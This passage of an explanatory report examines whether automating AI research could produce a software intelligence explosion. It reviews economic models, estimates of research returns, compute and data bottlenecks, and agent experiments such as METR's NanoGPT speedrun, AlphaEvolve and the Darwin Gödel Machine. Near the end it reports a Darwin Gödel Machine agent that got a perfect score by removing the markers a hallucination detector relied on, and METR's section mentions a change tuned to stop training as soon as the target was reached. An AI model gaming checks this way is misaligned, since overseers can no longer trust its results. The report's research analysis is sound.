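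The 6.5 figure assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. If some improvements work only at larger scale, they will add less capability on fixed compute, and the threshold will be higher. The formula for the return to research holds only while efficiency grows steadily, so it would fail once an acceleration began. Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. Given these uncertainties, the 9% and 15% figures don't establish that the loop is safely below the threshold.

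### An acceleration limited to AI research

Meeting the condition would not necessarily make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities belong in the loop. For instance, models might keep getting better at speeding up training while improving slowly at running a hospital ward, for lack of suitable data.

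For broad capabilities to accelerate too, gains in efficiency must keep carrying over to them. This adds a term to the condition. Cunningham and colleagues call this term a superelasticity, meaning the percentage change in an elasticity when efficiency rises by one percent. If each gain in efficiency improves broad capability less than the one before, the term is negative, and E must exceed 1 by enough to offset it. Narrow progress could still spread, for example if a system working on benchmark scores discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

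### If AI replaced every researcher

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson define ASARA and ask the question for the period after AI has replaced all the researchers. They assume hardware stays fixed, so only software can improve.

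A simple example in the report starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers and each later one needs 50% more than the last, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and all of them fit into eight months. The tipping point comes when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

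This example concerns the efficiency of running an AI model, while Cunningham and colleagues' main model tracks the efficiency of training. In an appendix they add a second loop, in which better models find ways to run AI with less compute, so the same chips can support more AI research. This loop adds to the first and could push the combined feedback over the threshold, though they think it is currently weak because agents seem to run out of easy improvements quickly.

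Forethought measures the balance with r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. It plays the same role as the return to research. With full automation, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so effort grows in proportion to software, and the loop sustains its acceleration if r is greater than 1. If extra researchers don't get in one another's way, r converts to the total elasticity as E = 2 − 1/r.

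Most estimates of r come from Epoch AI, which measures research effort by the number of people in a field. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Forethought estimates r at about 4 for algorithms in general by dividing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in the number of programmers.

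These estimates count only some kinds of progress, so Forethought raises them. Better prompting and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double r, and entirely new capabilities might double it again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4, which Forethought then lowers to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had more hardware every year, and the feedback loop would have to run without that growth.

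At the low end of this range, r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the high end, r = 2, it takes about 30% less time. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about four and a half years at r = 0.7 but less than five months at r = 1.4. The adjustments are rough guesses in both directions, and the geometric midpoint of the final range is exactly 1. Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely", which seems fair if that means roughly an even chance.

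Davidson and Houlden (2025) examine how fast and how large such an explosion would be. Under their definition of ASARA, the laboratory would have 900 times as much thinking as before (30 systems for each researcher, at 30 times human speed). This increase would speed up research immediately, whatever the value of r. How far progress went after that would depend on r and on how much the first systems could still be improved. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to be just above the first ASARA systems, since nothing suggests that humans are near the limit of intelligence.

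### Whether a million researchers can work at once

Both calculations infer the effect of a vast AI workforce from decades when the number of researchers grew much more slowly. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to this inference. In the Jones equation, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether ten or ten million are already at work. Trammell thinks this can't be right. A robot factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers it brought in, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it.

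AI research has similar limits. Each step of a training run has to wait for the previous one, and extra chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make any single run faster. A million AI researchers would also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once. Tools that coordinate many agents, such as Anthropic's agent teams, raise this ceiling.

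What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises as fast as the number of researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to allow ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

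The objection weakens only the case for an explosion. If efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort in the past, the loop will not explode in Trammell's model either. But if it has grown faster, as most of Forethought's estimates suggest, an explosion is no longer guaranteed. Trammell still expects one eventually, partly because AI systems doing research can share code and results without years of training, and partly because each of them may become more intelligent. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents stop helping. He says hardly anyone has studied this.

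### The loop through revenue and investment

The discussion so far has assumed that staff and compute stay fixed. But a better model also earns more money, which its developer can spend on chips and data for the next one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this economic loop with the technological one between fields of research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

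The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it can't be used to estimate how close today's laboratories are to that point. Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to add the economic loop to their own condition. Growth accelerates if three terms add up to more than 1. The first is the loop from efficiency to capability and back, which is a little under 0.6 using the 9% figure. The second covers revenue that pays for training compute and data, which raise capability directly. The third covers revenue that pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which raise efficiency.

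The economic terms would therefore have to supply a little over 0.4. Training compute alone could do this if each ECI point raised a developer's revenue by 6% or 7%, and if investment in compute rose in proportion. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which makes this condition seem easy to meet, but revenue also grows because people hear about a product and learn to use it. Current revenue is also a poor guide to what a developer can spend, because much of the money comes from investors, who base their funding on what they expect a future model to earn.

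One company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry can't. For the loop to work at that scale, AI has to raise output across the economy. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* in World Commerce Review, each dollar the economy spends on running AI models must ultimately return more than a dollar in output. So far the effect is small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

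Self-improving software may also matter less for growth than machines that can build more machines. In a review of research on the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research and development would bring that increase sooner but might not cause it alone.

AI could also help design better chips and make more of them. In a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) treat software, chip technology and chip production as three separate feedback loops. Only the software loop can run on a fixed stock of chips.

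## Whether compute and data would hold the loop back

A laboratory that replaced its researchers with a million AI systems would still have to test their ideas on the chips it already had. Whether the software loop could continue on fixed hardware therefore depends on how much extra thinking can make up for experiments the laboratory lacks the chips to run.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if the scarce one limits output. A bakery without mixers can hire people to knead, but a bakery with one oven can't bake much more bread by hiring bakers. Researchers could substitute for chips if having more of them led to better designed and more carefully chosen experiments. But if every idea eventually needs a large test run, researchers and chips are complements.

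Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Values above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements. The usual formula for research effort, with compute K, labour L and equal weights, is

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

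The table uses this formula to show how many times research effort grows when a laboratory adds researchers but no compute.

| σ | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Software progress could accelerate greatly even if compute and labour are complements. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson) estimates that, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, unlimited AI labour would speed it up about 30-fold. But any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. An explosion would then require progress to speed up even with a constant human staff, which is unlikely given the estimates for the Jones equation.

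### What four laboratories' budgets imply

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their budgets between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job listings, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and σ measures how strongly the firms responded by using more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated it as the slope from a regression of the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the wage divided by the compute price.

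This baseline gave 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a firm can run near the size of its frontier model, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This gives an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

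The two specifications give opposite answers because the price of the same purchases falls in one and rises in the other. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages double, the frontier training run grows a hundredfold, and the share of the budget that goes to wages falls. The baseline uses the price of a unit of compute, which is now a tenth of what it was, so firms appear to have shifted spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. The second specification uses the price of an experiment at frontier scale, which has risen tenfold, so firms appear to have shifted spending towards something that was getting more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

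One reason to prefer the second specification is that adding the size of the training run to the regression completely changes the estimate, which shouldn't happen if raw compute were the right input. But the data behind this specification are weaker. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the firms spent on research, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every firm in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. The baseline estimate is not very secure either. With compute prices calculated another way, it drops to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements, though the margin of error includes 1.

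A reader of Davidson's post raised a different objection to the compute bottleneck, arguing that the ratio of labour to compute has varied by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. Davidson agreed that this was a strong argument against the simple model, but said it was weaker if the input that matters is near-frontier experiments.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the intermediate case, where σ is 1. They estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending, so AI labour drives only the remaining third of research effort. That cuts the return to research to a third and puts all their central estimates below the level at which the loop keeps accelerating on its own.

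### Where research compute goes

Whitfill and Wu's assumption that other research uses one-third as much compute as final training runs looks odd beside Epoch AI's figures. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024, with 10%, or about half a billion dollars, going to final training runs. Epoch AI calculated this share by estimating the cost of the final run for each model OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, leaving out the smaller runs that prepare for it. These figures imply that other research used nine times as much compute as final training. Getting the ratio wrong would not bias Whitfill and Wu's estimates as long as the true ratio stayed constant, but outsiders evidently know little about the ratio.

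Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also include synthetic data and models that the company never released in the 90%, along with experiments. They find similar proportions at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published accounts when they went public. These companies have much less compute than OpenAI and could in principle copy its discoveries, yet Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that they still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. That fits the view that ideas are of little use until someone has tested them, but better judgement might still save a lot of this spending.

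The supply of chips available to AI laboratories is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A laboratory can grow this fast for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, the whole industry would have to build compute faster, and it already invests close to $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

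### Algorithms that need scale

A shortage of compute could also weaken the loop later, by making better algorithms less useful once researchers have found them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the newer components of a small Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the Transformer itself, cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

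Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimate that switching to the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla method of dividing compute between a larger network and more data, which also helps more at scale, adds a further factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year in the paper's current version. For a tiny training run of around 10^16 calculations, they find that the same decade of progress may reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 20.

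The extrapolation is long, since their largest network had 29 million weights and 2023 compute budgets were about a million times larger than the smallest runs they fitted. They also note that nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as carefully as Transformers, so the gap between them could be smaller than estimated. Still, the two changes account for most of the gain even if the estimated difference in scaling is off by 25% in either direction.

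Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, where capability C is training compute T multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality A and T.

| Change | A | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Algorithms improve twofold | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Algorithms improve another hundredfold | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Compute doubles | 1,000 | 20 | 400 |
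| Compute doubles again | 1,000 | 40 | 1,600 |

Once A reaches 10, better algorithms don't increase capability until the laboratory gets more compute. Each doubling of compute then quadruples capability, because it also lets the laboratory use better algorithms it had already discovered. An observer who calculated algorithmic progress the usual way, as C divided by T, would get 10, 20 and 40 in the last three rows and report rapid progress, although nobody had discovered anything since the third row.

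Something like this may have happened in practice. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but have a constant twofold advantage, and so show no progress, when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The toy case overstates the problem, since small runs did gain something in practice, but historical rates of algorithmic progress are still a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve on fixed chips.

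### How much of the progress is data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the progress compute doesn't explain comes from better training data, so calling it "algorithmic progress" is misleading. If he is right, a shortage of good data could stall the loop however clever the AI researchers were. He accepts that algorithms have begun to contribute more, citing reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's changes to attention and a new optimiser, Muon. But he attributes even the gains from reinforcement learning partly to data, since a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before rewards can teach it anything.

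Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim directly in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public dataset. They trained models on combinations of these and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The joint gain averaged a factor of 1.57 per year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44 rather than 15, so here too the improvements overlap.

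This supports Millidge's claim for small models, but it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. They didn't test datasets, and most of the gain they found comes from the Transformer, introduced in 2017, before Patel and Han's starting point. Millidge's claim is about progress since then.

The stronger evidence against him concerns scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of much larger runs, in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Patel and Han themselves expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have room for mediocre text and need a lot of it. They also think model research helped mainly by making huge runs possible, because it stopped training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a test of small models can't detect that benefit.

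Even if most progress comes from better data, AI might make those improvements. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, observes that many past improvements in datasets are the kind that automated researchers could find by training on different mixtures and comparing the results. The gains from better filtering of a fixed stock of web pages must run out eventually, but Cunningham and colleagues expect data for the later stages of training to be easier to expand, since AI can help build new reinforcement learning tasks.

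Examples of people doing their jobs may be the hardest data to replace. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, and concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. The objection seems weaker for AI research than for nursing or plumbing, because AI laboratories produce records of their research as they do it.

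### Getting more from the same chips

If a trial at a thousandth of frontier size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand trials with the compute that one full-size trial would use. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this speeds up research but doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the advantage is a fixed multiple. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it could do so indefinitely. The changes that helped most at scale looked modest in small runs, and others might look harmful there, so a laboratory that tested only small models would discard them.

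The gain from choosing experiments better is also limited. If nine in ten experiments are wasted and AI could identify all of those in advance, the laboratory would get at most ten times as many useful results from the same chips.

Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the loop eases its own constraint. Whitfill and Wu counter that doubling efficiency lets a laboratory reproduce last year's model with half the compute, but if the next model uses all the chips available, a full-size test of it takes as long as before. Forethought is right about research that can proceed on models of a given capability, and Whitfill and Wu are right about questions that arise only at the current frontier. Fixed hardware would at least stop the frontier run from growing, and that growth is why near-frontier experiments needed so much compute in Whitfill and Wu's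 data.

Cunningham and colleagues reply, more fundamentally, that researchers may have found algorithms that favour scale because their employers kept adding compute and rewarded whatever used it. An AI told to improve itself with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that get more from small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the past decade's record how many such methods exist.

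### The experiment that would settle it

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of existing data would add little. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the state of the art. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the budget data, in which wages, chip prices and the size of training runs rose or fell together. They also want tests of how well small-scale improvements carry over to larger runs, and of how much progress comes from data. Gundlach and colleagues have done some of the tests on larger runs, and Patel and Han's study is a small test of the contribution of data.

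In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomised budgets among the data they wanted from laboratories, and called the existing estimates of substitution inconclusive. Because the full experiment would be expensive, they suggested using AI agents in place of human researchers. It would be cheaper still for laboratories to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

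The survey would probably not settle much. In the table of substitution values, doubling the number of researchers raises effort 1.3-fold when σ is 0.5 and 1.5-fold when σ is 2.58, a difference smaller than the error in most managers' guesses. With a thousand times as many researchers, effort rises 2-fold and 330-fold respectively. A laboratory could vary the number of agents that widely. But Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether the agents' discoveries hold at the frontier would take a frontier-sized training run, and very few organisations can afford one.

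## Experiments in which AI improves code or algorithms against a fixed score

Testing a small program takes far less compute than a frontier training run, so many experiments on whether AI can improve AI software share a simple design. People choose a problem, supply a starting program and fix an automatic score, such as the program's running time. They add checks so that an agent can't improve the score by breaking the program. The agent then proposes a change, runs the new version, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats this until its budget runs out.

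The design works because testing a proposed improvement takes little time and compute. An agent with poor research taste can still make progress when a trial takes two minutes, because each bad idea wastes very little of either. Most ideas have to be good before anyone runs them if a trial takes two months.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, one run takes about 85 seconds on eight Nvidia H100 chips and costs about 60 cents at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. By contrast, METR (2026) notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it can accurately measure how a new pretraining algorithm affects a frontier model.

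### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. The faster version must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

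Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up, because the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives an example from another benchmark, where an agent made a program 142 times faster by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard mathematics library. Frontier developers removed waste of that kind long ago. On the heavily optimised NanoGPT code, a 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours. In one working day, a skilled researcher could make Anthropic's starting code four times faster but improve NanoGPT by only half a percent.

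The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. The rise from threefold to 52-fold in eleven months is real progress at this kind of work. The later result is harder to equate to an amount of human work, because the human estimate stops at fourfold. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this part of research. Claude did go far beyond what a person achieves in a day, but the figures don't show what an expert could do with the same code in a month.

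Tests like this one are also becoming less useful to Anthropic. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company reported that recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of its automated AI research tasks, and that it still reported the scores only to show the trend. By September it had stopped running those tasks on its newest model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

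### What agents gain per dollar on NanoGPT

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have already spent two years improving the code. Contestants use fixed hardware to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 until its prediction error on a sample of web text falls to a fixed level. They may change the architecture, the training method and the software. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

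METR used the speedrun to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

To find the human rate, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% speed-up, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every submission, and raised those estimates to match what the contributors remembered. The result was about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This is probably too low, because METR left out another 500 hours or so that one contributor reported spending on thinking and chatting about ideas. METR's estimate for all contributors over two years is only about 1,650 hours.

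METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to pay for both running the model and running its experiments. The agents started from the March 2026 record and had 32 chips for up to five days.

The improvements that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 logged disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that keeps the best-scoring variants will keep some that scored well only by chance. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. If none of them had any effect, and each timing had a random error of 0.3%, the best would still have looked about 0.9% faster. METR therefore reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times.

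After this check, the other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with speed-ups of about 1.5% and 1%. At METR's human rate, $10,000 of labour would have bought a speed-up of about 4%.

METR also recalculated the horizons using a lower and a higher cost of human work. Dividing each horizon by the cost used to calculate it gives the agent's speed-up at the crossing point.

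| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 horizon | Implied speed-up | GPT-5.5 horizon | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

The horizon is uncertain, since the same Opus 4.8 run gives a horizon anywhere from $120 to $14,400 depending on what human work costs. The shape of the curve is more reliable. Opus 4.8 made nearly all its progress in the first $3,300 of spending, and GPT-5.5 in the first $2,300.

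Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR attributes much of the agents' inefficiency to its own set-up. It expects a better set-up to reduce the cost of achieving the same gains, but probably not to produce larger ones.

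The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' ideas and judged about 70% of them good enough to adopt. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text to the chips, which the agent found by studying how long each training step took. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful on other models. He also rejected changes tuned too closely to the target, such as a rule that in effect stopped training as soon as the error reached the required level.

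METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in the NanoGPT speedrun. The starting record already contained some AI-generated improvements, which left less for agents to find. The figures are also becoming outdated. In METR's later evaluation for Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a budget version of the speedrun, though METR adds that Anthropic may have optimised the models' training for similar tasks.

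### Why the gains tail off

An agent may make more progress than a person with the first $3,000, but a laboratory can't repeat that progress just by spending another $3,000 to run it again. Cunningham and Shetty explain why with a model of apple-picking, in which the apples are undiscovered improvements. A person can reach the whole tree, while a robot picks faster but reaches only the low branches. Once the low apples are gone, a second robot of the same height can't reach any of the rest.

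Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x the amount spent on each picker, and r the rate at which that spending finds apples, with H for humans and A for agents. The share of apples left is then

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low branches, where both the agent and people work, and the second covers the high branches, where only people work. The table assumes that the agent finds apples ten times as fast per dollar as people do (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1) but can reach only 30% of them.

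| Units spent | Apples picked by agent alone | By people alone | By the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| 4 | 29% | 33% | 40% |
| 8 | 30% | 55% | 60% |

In this example, people overtake the agent after about 3.4 units of spending, which is the expenditure horizon. A sensible manager would switch to people much earlier, after about 1.35 units, when the next dollar buys as much progress from people as from the agent. From then on, people make progress at the same percentage rate as they would have without the agent, but from a better starting point. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents therefore gives a one-time jump, whereas most economic models of AI research assume that better AI speeds up research permanently. These jumps are also a reason to expect progress in stages.

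Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that, as of March 2026, an agent's one-time contribution to frontier optimisation problems was worth about a week of professional work. In another passage they put it at about a month, and they call their reading of the evidence very loose. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 is about 22 hours of work at METR's assumed wage.

METR's curves fit the model fairly well, since the agents led at first and then fell behind. The curves don't prove there is a ceiling, though. METR describes the newer AI models' gains as roughly constant for each doubling of spending into the thousands of dollars, which means steeply diminishing returns but not necessarily a limit. The model also assumes that the tree doesn't grow. In practice, a person who invents a new component gives agents new settings to tune, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge.

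The model allows for a self-sustaining loop if better agents find enough improvements to make the next agents more capable. Each doubling of an agent's time horizon would have to make it good enough at optimisation to give the next generation more than one doubling. Whether this happens depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered, and we can't infer that for the whole of AI development from one small benchmark.

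### AlphaEvolve and Google's training stack

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has improved software that Google uses to train its own models. An engineer gives it a program, marks the parts it may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Google's Gemini models then propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs each new program, stores the promising ones in a database, and gives some of them to the models as material for the next round. This is an evolutionary algorithm in which language models write the mutations, so the changes need not be random.

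Cunningham and Shetty cite two of AlphaEvolve's results at Google. It made an important kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, and it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Google DeepMind reported further results, including a speed-up of about 32% in an attention kernel and a small simplification of a circuit for a future chip. It said the work on the Gemini kernel took days of automated experiments instead of the months engineers would have needed.

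The faster kernel that AlphaEvolve found cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. Given the size of the kernel's speedup, this implies that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it grows by 1% every three or four days. AlphaEvolve would need to find dozens of such savings a year to account for a substantial part of that growth.

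Still, this is partial recursive self-improvement, because Gemini models helped reduce the compute needed to train later Gemini models. The result also held at full scale, whereas results from small training experiments may not. A kernel has to carry out the same calculation however large the model is, so engineers can check its output and time it without training a new model. Because the calculation stays the same, the improvement barely affected what the later models were like. A faster way to multiply two tables of numbers saves compute, and people decided how to use the savings.

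### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program an engineer gives it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that improves its own code. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can give such a proof for a practical coding agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues used a test instead.

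Each agent consists of a language model and Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The process starts with one simple agent and an archive. At each step it picks a parent from the archive, usually one with a good score or few offspring. The parent examines a record of tasks it failed, proposes a change to its own code and writes the new version. The process then tests the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker agents stay in the archive too, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to one that does.

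After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on a version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. The changes also helped when Zhang, Hu and colleagues put a different language model into the agent, so the gains didn't depend only on the original model.

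The language model itself never changed, so by this report's definition the machine had no successor and did not recursively self-improve, although it comes closer than AlphaEvolve to the popular picture of a program that rewrites itself. A fixed model also limits how far the process can go. In the apple-picking model, better tools let the robot pick faster and perhaps reach a little higher, but most of its height comes from the language model. Newly trained models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench, according to Anthropic.

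Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found a case of cheating. They asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used, and scored each version with an automatic detector that was easy to run but didn't measure false claims directly. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on.

### AI-found training methods in 2026

In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy used an agent to improve the training recipe of nanochat, his small open-source language model project. For each change to the recipe, the agent trained a model for about five minutes on one chip and kept the change if the prediction error fell. Over roughly two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together. According to Cunningham and Shetty, these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance by about 11%.

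This is the best 2026 example of AI finding training methods because Karpathy had already tuned the recipe by hand without finding these improvements, and he confirmed that their gains added together. Most of the changes adjusted existing settings, such as the constants of the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. A few changed only the random seed, which determines the random choices in a run, so those gains may be luck. Karpathy wrote that the work was not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research.

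The agent searched for improvements on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy reported that its changes also helped a 24-layer model. That is a useful check, but both models are tiny by frontier standards. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* warns that the NanoGPT speedrun, which uses models of similar size, misses effects that depend on scale.

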